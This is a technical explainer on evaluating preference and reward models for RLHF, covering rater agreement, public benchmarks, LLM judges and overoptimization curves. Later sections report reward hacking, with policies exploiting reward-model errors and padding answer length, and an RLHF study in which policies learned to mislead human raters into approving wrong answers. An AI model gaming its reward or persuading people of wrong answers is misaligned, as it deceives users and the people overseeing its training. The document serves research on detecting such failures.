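Software settings can also change accuracy by more than half a percentage point. In Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, one reward model scored the same 985 pairs of responses at different batch sizes (the number of texts processed at once). Its agreement with the labels was 76.4% with batches of one, 77.1% with five and 77.6% with twenty. In another case, faulty software gave five copies of the same text scores from −1.98 to −2.74. Interconnects considers errors of 1–3% unavoidable on most results of this kind. A team should keep the settings fixed and score some texts twice before attributing a small difference to anything other than the software.

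Comparisons that share a prompt provide less information than comparisons from different prompts, because a model that misjudges one response to a difficult question will often misjudge the others. If 500 comparisons come from 100 prompts, five per prompt, and results within a prompt have a correlation of 0.2, they give about the same precision as 280 independent comparisons. The margin of error grows from ±4.0 to ±5.4 points.

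The team also has to choose between more pairs and more labels per pair. Suppose that on every pair 85% of people prefer the same response, and the model picks that response on 80% of pairs. With a budget of 2,000 labels, one label on each of 2,000 pairs gives an accuracy estimate with a margin of error of ±2.0 points, while five labels on each of 400 pairs give ±3.2. Labeling more pairs makes the estimate more precise, but the team needs repeated labels to measure how much people disagree. One reasonable compromise is to collect a single label on most pairs and five or more on a random subset.

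Breaking the results down by group widens the margins of error. If the team divides 2,000 comparisons evenly among ten topics, each topic has a margin of about ±6 points. There is also a 40% chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true accuracy, so a surprising result on one topic is a reason to collect more labels on that topic before changing the model.

### The ceiling that raters set

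No model can match every label when the raters disagree with one another. Suppose each rater independently picks the majority's response with probability q. Two raters agree if both pick it or neither does, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If two annotators agree 75% of the time, the probability q that one annotator's label matches the majority view is (1 + √(2 × 0.75 − 1))/2, or about 0.85. A perfect model of the majority view would therefore match a single label about 85% of the time, so a model with 70% accuracy is about 15 points short of perfect, not 30.

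A model will score higher against the majority vote of several raters than against a single rater. If each rater independently labels a pair correctly 85% of the time (q = 0.85), a perfect model matches the majority of three raters 94% of the time and the majority of five 97%. A team should therefore report how many raters labeled each pair alongside each accuracy figure.

The calculation assumes that people are equally divided on every pair. Some pairs are obvious and others are close, and this variation lowers the ceiling for any given rate of agreement. To see by how much, let v be the majority's lead on a pair, so that v is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if people split evenly. Then

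agreement = (1 + average of v²)/2

ceiling = (1 + average of v)/2

Since v is never more than 1, its average is at least the average of v², so the ceiling can't be lower than the rate of agreement. It also can't exceed the 85% from the simpler formula. So if raters agree about 75% of the time, as InstructGPT's did, the ceiling is between 75% and 85%.

Shen, Sharma and Qin cite human agreement of 76% for summaries, which implies that the best possible score for a preference model is between 76% and 86%. The larger evaluator in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment matched 79.5% of the labels on Reddit summaries. If those labels were about as consistent, the evaluator could have been nearly 7 points below the best possible score or could already have reached it.

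Collecting labels from several raters on each pair can narrow this range. The team hides one rater's label on each pair and checks how often it matches the majority of the other raters' labels. The result slightly underestimates the ceiling, because the majority of a handful of raters will sometimes disagree with the majority of the whole population.

None of these calculations can detect a mistake that most raters make, because the formula treats the majority's choice as the right one.

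### When raters want different things

The simple formula also assumes that raters disagree only because they make mistakes, and would agree if they were more careful. This is often false when their values differ. Suppose 70% of raters belong to one group and 30% to another. Everyone agrees on three quarters of the pairs, and the two groups choose opposite responses on the rest. A model that follows the overall majority matches 92.5% of all labels. It matches all of the larger group's labels but only 75% of the smaller group's. With the pooled agreement of 89.5%, the formula gives a ceiling of about 94%, on the assumption that all the disagreement is random error.

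Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) study this problem as "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is. A choice also leaves out how strongly the rater feels. If 60% of people slightly prefer a blunt reply and 40% find it hurtful, standard training gives the blunt reply the higher score.

In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that a single score doesn't record whether people disagreed about a judgment, citing Siththaranjan and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues (2024). (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Proposed remedies include models that adapt to each person and models that predict a distribution of scores. A team with an ordinary preference model can at least recruit enough people from each relevant group to measure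 the model's accuracy for each group, and compare its predicted probabilities with how people's judgments actually split.

Asking raters to judge some pairs again a week or more later helps separate slips from differences in values. Suppose two raters agree 75% of the time. If each rater repeats their own choices only 75% of the time, random variation within people can explain all the disagreement between them. If they do so 95% of the time, most of the disagreement reflects stable differences. Raters who remember their earlier answers will look more stable than they are, so the repeated pairs should be well spread out.

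### Whether the labels measure preferences at all

Methods for combining preferences assume that raters have preferences to combine. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should test this assumption first, using methods that survey researchers and psychologists have developed over sixty years. In 1964, Converse reported that on many policy issues, many people's answers had almost no correlation with the answers they had given to the same question earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues describe three ways in which a label can fail to reflect a real preference:

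- **Non-attitude:** The rater has no opinion but gives an answer because the task requires one.
- **Constructed preference:** The rater forms an opinion on the spot, and a different wording or mood would have produced another. For example, people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate.
- **Measurement artifact:** The rater misunderstood the task or didn't read the response.

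Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two public datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies from 1 to 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had given the same reply to the same prompt ratings at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a real but unsettled preference.

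These numbers show that unstable ratings exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. The paper also reports large differences in 136 pairs of similar items, or 19.9% of the pairs it examined. In about half of these pairs, the person was rating two different replies, which may well have deserved different scores. The researchers also relied on judgment to classify the cases. They counted all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but they had used the type of content to help decide the category.

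In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they thought differed only in wording. In 16.7% of 281 cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. The rate was 5% for questions about bank executives' education and 24% for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the average scores for the reactor prompts differed by 15 points, so raters may have seen a real difference between them.

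Inconsistent raters can change the final labels. Ghafouri and colleagues measured each rater's consistency on topics such as privacy or self-harm. They divided the variance of the rater's scores on a topic by the variance expected from a random selection of that rater's scores. Raters with a below-average ratio, whom they consider more consistent, rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others. In the paper's main text, they report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

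The simulation behind this result, described in an appendix, repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the consistent raters voted, and on 11 when only the inconsistent ones did. The paper does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%, which could be 17 changes out of about 91 prompts, or all 28 changes out of about 150.

The reversals show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered labels are better. Prompts on one topic can differ in how harmful they are. A careful rater who scores mild prompts low and severe ones high will have a larger variance than someone who scores them all 90, and could count as less consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering by this measure improves a reward model.

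Ghafouri and colleagues also discuss several objections. One is that random errors cancel out when a model learns from many labels. The experiment with reversed labels supports this for random errors, but they reply that the errors they describe often depend on wording or task design, and averaging can't remove those. Another objection is that models trained on human preferences work well in practice. They suggest that the errors may be harmless in ordinary use, that models may learn the real pattern despite them, or that the tests of those models may contain the same errors, but they leave open which explanation is right. A third objection is that raters were inattentive. They reply that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks. But people can pass a few checks without paying attention to every question, so inattention could still explain some of the swings.

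Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking each rater's consistency by repeating 5–8% of their items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and 15 to 20 repeats per rater. A rater who chooses at random between two responses will repeat the same choice about half the time. At 50 cents a label, a 5% repeat rate adds only $250 to a $5,000 project. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend giving raters an "unsure" option, enough time, and specific questions such as "Is it accurate?" instead of "Is it helpful?"

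Specific questions matter because asking the same question again won't show that raters understand it differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each could still answer consistently every time. To find such differences, the team needs to interview some of the raters or compare how different groups respond to particular items.

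### What public tests check

A public test is a convenient supplement to new human labels, but its criteria for a right answer may differ from the team's. *RewardBench 2*, from the Allen Institute for AI and collaborators, has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and human votes did not decide the right answers in any of them.

| Domain | Prompts | What a right answer does | How the researchers identified it |
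|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Follows a rule, such as not using the letter "u" | Programs checked the rule, and people checked that the answer was still good |
| Mathematics | 183 | Solves the problem | A majority vote among models' answers, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies, as the request requires | GPT-4o applied written criteria, then people checked every item |
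| Focus | 495 | Stays on topic | Models wrote the wrong answers to order, and people checked the method but not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Gives one of several correct answers | People checked the answers |

The tests focus on correctness because preferences are subjective and people disagree about them. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can recognise many kinds of error, but weaker evidence about how it judges tone, level of detail and other matters of taste. The factuality labels also depend on language models. Requiring two models to agree removes some mistakes, but it keeps any that both make and drops the cases on which they differ, which may be the hardest.

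In every domain except Ties, the model scores one right answer and three wrong ones, and it succeeds if the right one scores highest. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. These results aren't comparable with accuracy on pairs, because a model that ranks the right answer above each wrong one 80% of the time could get anywhere from 40% to 80% on this test, depending on how often its mistakes fall on the same prompts.

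The Ties domain has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. This checks whether the model arbitrarily scores some correct answers much higher than others, such as "red" over "green", which a policy could learn to exploit.

The overall score is a simple average of the six domains, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts. The best model in the original paper, an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1. It scored 98.4 on Focus and 96.7 on Safety, but only 66.3 on precise instructions. If we treat each domain's score as a simple percentage, that average has a margin of error of about ±2 points because some domains have few prompts.

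Most of the higher scores from 2026 come from prompted language models that follow detailed instructions. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a judge identifies how two responses differ, writes criteria for that pair, and compares the responses on each criterion. In *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a judge chooses among checklists, reference answers and tools. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines criteria written for each prompt with an overall score and code-based checks.

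| System | Average on *RewardBench 2* | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, simple prompt | 81.1 | Chen and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 84.1 | *RewardBench 2* |
| Qwen3.5-27B with Skill-RM | 85.0 | Chen and colleagues |
| Criteria, overall score and code checks | 85.1 | *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* |
| Qwen3.5-27B with Skill-RM and extra material for each item | 86.0 | Chen and colleagues |
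| Qwen3-235B with Open Rubric System | 90.7 | Jia and colleagues |

The systems between 84 and 86 are too close to rank with confidence from these averages alone. Scoring methods can also differ. *VERA*, from October 2026, warns that its averages are not comparable with the published ones, because its judges pick one answer in the Ties domain and give no score gaps.

The highest score depends partly on the judge's instructions. Jia and colleagues' system scored 90.7, but it scored 85.4 with the same judge and an earlier version of the general guidelines. They improved the guidelines using about 2,000 human-labelled pairs that were separate from the benchmark. A team that instead revised its instructions until the benchmark score rose would be training on the test set.

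Public tests can reveal serious weaknesses in a preference model, such as poor handling of precise instructions. But their prompts may differ from the team's own, and *UNMASK* found that models can pass some items by recognising superficial clues. A high score also may not lead to a better policy.

### Language models as judges

Many teams replace human raters with a prompted language model, called a judge, because it is faster and cheaper. Running the judge several times on the same pair of responses shows only whether its answers are consistent, and Norman and colleagues' judges were highly consistent even though the order of the responses biased their choices. Comparing its answers with those of a second judge from another developer is a better check, but even close agreement between judges does not show that they agree with people.

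*EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests how well AI systems that act in the physical world recognise risks. Two other language models rescored five systems' responses that GPT-5 had already judged. The scores changed by about 1 percentage point on average and never by more than 1.5. One new judge ranked the systems in the same order as GPT-5, while the other reordered three that had been within 1.9 points of one another. All the judges had the same reference answers and criteria, which probably helped them agree.

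*FaithfulBench* (2026), which tests whether AI advice respects users' stated religious beliefs, compared two judges on almost 100,000 verdicts. Their scores correlated at 0.83. One judge, Gemini 3.6 Flash, rated its own advice 0.119 on average, while the other judge rated it 0.087. The difference was too small to change Gemini's rank. A second judge can reveal such favouritism, but not a religious misunderstanding that both judges share.

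In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked 25 language models to describe their own behaviour, then had 151 people and three language-model judges rate how the 25 actually behaved. People and judges agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.51 over five traits. On one trait, responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who used only the judges would have concluded that these self-descriptions were fairly accurate.

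This is suggestive evidence that language models share ideas about good behaviour that people don't. The difference appeared on only one of five traits, and its p-value of 0.04 is not corrected for multiple tests. Contreras also found that verbosity ratings correlated much more strongly with word count for the judges (0.87) than for people (0.44). Noise in the human ratings could explain much of that gap, since their reliability was only 0.31 and correcting for it raises the human correlation to 0.79.

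Shared errors are a particular problem when the judge is used to check a reward model, because both may have learned from similar text and preference data. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of comparisons. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of comparisons and are right on 94% of those. If they share half their errors, they agree on 80% but are right on only 87.5% of those. If they share all their errors, they always agree and are right 80% of the time. Higher agreement with the judge can therefore be weaker evidence that the reward model is right.

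Researchers can correct for the judge's errors by having people label a random sample of the comparisons it labels. Suppose the reward model matches the judge on 78% of 10,000 comparisons. On 500 of them that people also labelled, it matches the judge 79% of the time and people 71% of the time. Agreement with the judge overstates agreement with people by 8 points in this sample, so subtracting 8 points from 78% gives a corrected estimate of 70%.

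The judge's extra labels may make that estimate only slightly more precise. If the judge and the human labels differ on 20% of comparisons, the corrected figure has a margin of ±3.9 points, compared with ±4.0 from the 500 human labels alone. If they differ on only 10%, the margin falls to about ±2.8. A team should therefore measure how often the judge agrees with people on the team's own data before deciding how many fewer human labels to collect.

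## How to check a preference model by what it trains

Human judgments on stored responses show how well a preference model ranks those responses. But best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning search for the responses the model scores highest, and these can be bad even if the model does well on ordinary comparisons. To find out whether they are, a team has to optimize a policy against the model and ask people to judge the results.

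### Rare flaws that optimization finds

Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain a flaw, such as an invented citation, and every copy of the preference model scores these responses above all others. Best-of-n selection then returns a flawed response whenever at least one of the n candidates has the flaw. The probability of that is

1 − 0.99^n

This is 15% for best-of-16, 47% for best-of-64 and 92% for best-of-256.

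The flaw has little effect on accuracy, because only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one flawed response. If the model is wrong on all of these and right on 70% of the others, its accuracy is 68.6%. A test with 500 comparisons has a margin of error of about ±4 points, so it could easily miss this 1.4-point drop. A seed study would miss the flaw too, since the copies agree. But of 100 responses selected by best-of-64, about 47 would have the flaw, and anyone who checked the citations would soon notice.

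*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by calculating what happens when a reward model misranks different parts of the quality range. If the errors are among the highest-scoring responses, the policy's win rate can look acceptable under light optimization, then collapse as optimization increases. The win rate soon approaches the best possible if the model ranks the top 10% of responses correctly, even when it misjudges the rest.

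In reinforcement learning, the damage also depends on the strength of the KL penalty, λ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare two policies that are each the best possible for their training objective, one trained on the true reward and the other on a preference model's scores. Their Proposition 3 gives the true reward lost by using the preference model. If N is the model's error on a response (its score minus the true reward), the result is equivalent to

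loss = −Cov(true reward, e^(N/λ)) / average of e^(N/λ)

The covariance and the average are taken over responses from the policy trained on the true reward. An error of the same size on every response causes no loss, because the covariance is zero. The loss is positive when the model tends to give worse responses scores that are too high. The loss is very sensitive to λ when the penalty is weak, because the error is divided by λ inside the exponential.

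For example, suppose flawed responses have a true reward of 0 and all others have a true reward of 1. The preference model scores the others correctly but gives flawed responses 1.8. If the starting policy writes flawed responses 1% of the time, the trained policy writes them 5% of the time when λ is 0.5, 36% when it is 0.2 and 97% when it is 0.1. A policy trained on the true reward would almost never write them, so the loss is about 0.05, 0.35 and 0.97. When λ is 0.1, the loss can't grow much further, because nearly every response is already flawed.

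### Optimizing in steps and asking people

To test for such errors, the team optimizes a policy against the preference model at several strengths. With best-of-n, it might use n = 4, 16, 64 and 256, and it can draw the smaller sets from a single pool of 256 responses per prompt. With reinforcement learning, the team saves copies of the policy as training proceeds.

At each strength, people compare the optimized policy's responses with the starting model's responses to the same new prompts, without knowing which is which. The team plots the average preference-model score and the optimized policy's win rate against the strength of optimization. The win rate starts at 50%. If the score keeps rising after the win rate stops rising, further optimization is exploiting the model's errors, and the team should go back to an earlier step.

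Small declines in win rate are hard to detect. With 500 votes at each step, the difference between two win rates has a margin of error of about ±6 points, so a fall from 68% to 64% could be chance. Having people compare the two steps' responses directly is more efficient. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the later step would win about 45.5% of those comparisons, which 500 votes are just enough to distinguish from 50%. Once the team has chosen a stopping point, it should measure the win rate again on fresh prompts, because the highest of several noisy results is usually an overestimate.

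### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this curve systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, optimized policies against these models, and scored the results with the gold model.

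The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain in the gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The number α measures how quickly optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. Both depend on the reward model and the method of optimization. The first formula, for best-of-n, peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25 at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates. If β is 0.4 instead, the peak gain is half as large and comes at about 12 candidates. The second formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

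Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it also predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies optimized against them could improve further before declining. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Four passes through the same data gave no improvement over one.

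Random error alone would not normally produce the decline. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. When selection raises the score by one point, the true reward rises on average by

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If true quality and the noise in the score have equal variance, half of each gain in score is real. More noise makes quality rise more slowly with the score but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline in quality under strong optimization mainly to responses unlike the training data, for which the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds. Eisenstein and colleagues give the same explanation for the flaws shared by the models in their ensembles. A seed study could therefore find little noise in a preference model even though policies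 trained against it will still get worse under strong optimization.

Two other findings affect how a team should run its own test. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. The KL penalty acted only like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and a small penalty did help Coste and colleagues' ensembles.

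The main limitation is that the gold model defines true quality in these experiments, so they can't detect errors caused by a difference between people's labels and what people want. With real annotators, the decline could begin earlier.

### How later work has extended the curve

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference comparisons. It found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for response length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

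Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the number of candidates at which best-of-n reached its highest gold score. That peak score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the one before.

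For the smallest reward model, this rule explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, while growth in proportion to the number of comparisons explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence is much stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues' theory also suggests how much optimization a dataset can support. Its upper and lower bounds imply that ten times as many comparisons justify an increase in KL divergence of roughly 1.2 to 2.3. For best-of-n, that means about 3 to 10 times as many candidates. Doubling the data should therefore allow only slightly more safe optimization. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or trained policies, and they located each peak with the gold model, which a real team doesn't have.

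A team can estimate the beginning of the curve before it optimizes anything. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, start with a set of responses that several people have rated. They calculate how the average human rating would change if high-scoring responses became slightly more common. For a small KL divergence K,

gain in human rating ≈ A√K + BK

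This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n. A is √2 times the standard deviation of the human ratings times their correlation with the model's scores. B depends on how good the responses with extreme scores are, so two models with the same correlation can have different curves. If A is positive and B is negative, the gains start to level off.

On ratings of summaries, translations and stories, both numbers together predicted the gain on new items better than A alone. But Choi and colleagues tested the forecast only up to K = 0.10, which is below the KL divergence of even best-of-2 (about 0.19 by the usual formula). When they trained a policy, the gain was about half the ideal gain for the same divergence. The method can therefore help a team reject a poor preference model early, but it can't show where strong optimization starts to do harm.

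### Which test scores predict a good policy

Training a policy to test every candidate preference model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for measures that predict the outcome with less. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) checked such measures against human votes. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 human preferences between chatbot answers, along with questions whose answers software can check.

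They used nine leading reward models to train nine versions of the same policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The policy generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response that a reward model scored highest became the chosen response, and a randomly selected one became the rejected response. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the policy more likely to produce the chosen responses and less likely to produce the rejected ones.

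Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes on the trained policies and three unmodified models. The starting policy scored 1178, and the table shows the difference between each trained policy's score and that one. Each policy's score has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±10 points.

| Reward model used for training | Parameters | Change in the policy's score |
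|---|---|---|
| Athene | 70 billion | +38 |
| Athene | 8 billion | +31 |
| InternLM2 | 7 billion | +26 |
| OffsetBias (built on Llama 3) | 8 billion | +22 |
| ArmoRM (built on Llama 3) | 8 billion | +11 |
| Skywork (built on Llama 3.1) | 8 billion | −2 |
| Skywork (built on Gemma 2) | 27 billion | −5 |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | −5 |
| Nemotron-4 | 340 billion | −6 |

Four reward models clearly improved the policy, and four made it slightly worse, though within the margin of error. The best policy's lead of 38 points means people would prefer it to the starting policy about 55% of the time. Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, came last, and InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter model did better than its 20-billion-parameter one.

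The simplest measure, accuracy on individual human preferences, was the best predictor. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the policies' scores. They also used the reward models to rank 20 chatbots, but the match between those rankings and people's rankings had almost no correlation with the policies' success. A ranking of whole chatbots averages over thousands of answers, so it can hide many mistakes on individual pairs. Among these leading reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with a worse policy.

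A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted success slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. But nine models are too few to distinguish between these correlations. The 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one as high as 0.66.

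*RewardBench 2* tested more reward models, 113 in all, but relied mostly on automatic measures of quality. It used each one to choose the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses, so the benchmark is a good first guide when a reward model will be used to choose among responses.

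For reinforcement learning, the benchmark was much less informative. *RewardBench 2* trained policies with 17 reward models. Those with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some top-scoring reward models did badly because they were built on a different base model from the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompt. The paper therefore recommends applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to the team's own base model. However, sharing a base model does not guarantee a better policy. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B did not improve a policy built on the same model.

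*RewardBench 2* may also understate overoptimization, because it reports the best version of each policy saved during training. A policy that improved and then collapsed would look as good as one that stayed at its peak.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report such a collapse in *R-Align*. They compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. The models' accuracies were within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues then used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, while the other got much worse.

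They suggest that the second reward model often made the right choice for the wrong reason. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the better reply is the more sympathetic one. A reward model chooses that reply because it contains a bulleted list. The choice counts as correct on a benchmark, but a policy trained on such choices could learn to write more lists without showing more sympathy. On *RewardBench 2*, the reasons did not match the reference explanation in 36.7% of correct choices for the reward model whose policy collapsed, compared with 20.1% for the other.

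This is one comparison between two models, and the reasons they stated may not have determined their choices. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them. It scored its own reasons higher than those of any other model tested, which could partly reflect a preference for its own way of explaining. The collapse is stronger evidence than the explanation for it.

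Other experiments found that benchmark accuracy is a limited predictor of how well the trained policy performs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained policies with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Higher RewardBench scores did not always lead to better policies, and vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while response lengths were much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some are harmless or even useful in training. Giving more weight to the harmful errors usually made accuracy a better predictor of the policy's performance, but the correlation could still be weak.

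A team can use accuracy on human preferences to discard weak preference models, but it should train policies with the few that remain before choosing among them.

### How far a good result extends

If people prefer a trained policy's answers, that supports using the preference model with that policy, optimizer and strength of optimization. Changing any of them can expose new errors. A preference model that works well for best-of-16 may fail for best-of-256, and the *RewardBench 2* results show that success with best-of-n does not ensure success with reinforcement learning.

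A more capable policy may also find errors that a weaker one missed. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same KL divergence, which is some evidence against this. But they note that neither policy was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and advise caution in applying their results to stronger systems. A team should repeat the test whenever it replaces the policy or optimizes further than before.

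Human approval can be wrong if the policy has learned to write persuasive mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether answers were correct. After reinforcement learning, the policies were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about long stories and 18.3% for programming problems.

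These figures probably overstate how often ordinary training has this effect. In the story experiment, the training code cut the stories so short that the policy often couldn't have known the answer, and the reward model did not see the story at all. When other researchers used a newer policy and gave both models the full text, accuracy rose along with the reward, but they did not repeat the human study. Even so, the original experiment shows that people's approval can rise without any improvement in the answers. A team can check for this by having experts verify a sample of the responses that ordinary raters approved. If approval rises with optimization but the share of correct answers does not, the policy has become more persuasive but not more accurate.

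### Different values can explain the same choices

Even if careful judges like a policy at every strength tested, the preference model may not have recovered what people value. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions can often fit the same data equally well, even with unlimited data. They call this partial identifiability and analyse how it affects learning from comparisons and the policies that result.

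Some of this ambiguity, such as the arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt, is harmless. Other differences matter only for some uses. Suppose people always choose the better of two responses. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 for three responses would then lead to the same choices as scores of 0, 1.9 and 2, and best-of-n would select the same winner. But if the starting policy writes all three equally often and λ is 1, reinforcement learning makes the best response 2.7 times as likely as the second-best with the first set of scores, and only 1.1 times as likely with the second. The Bradley–Terry formula estimates the size of each gap from how often people choose each response, but the estimate is right only if the formula's assumptions about those choices are right.

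The most serious ambiguity is in how to score responses that the comparisons don't cover. One reward function might score answers by whether they are correct, and another by whether a rater would find them convincing. When raters have time to work out the price of the $40 shirt, both functions score the right answer higher. On a long tax calculation that the raters can't check, the second function might score a confident wrong answer higher. Policies trained with either function would look equally good if they were tested only on simple sums.

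To learn which function is right, the team needs new evidence from cases where the two functions differ, such as experts' judgments of tax calculations that ordinary raters found convincing. Training more copies with different seeds can't show which is right, because every copy could learn the same wrong function.
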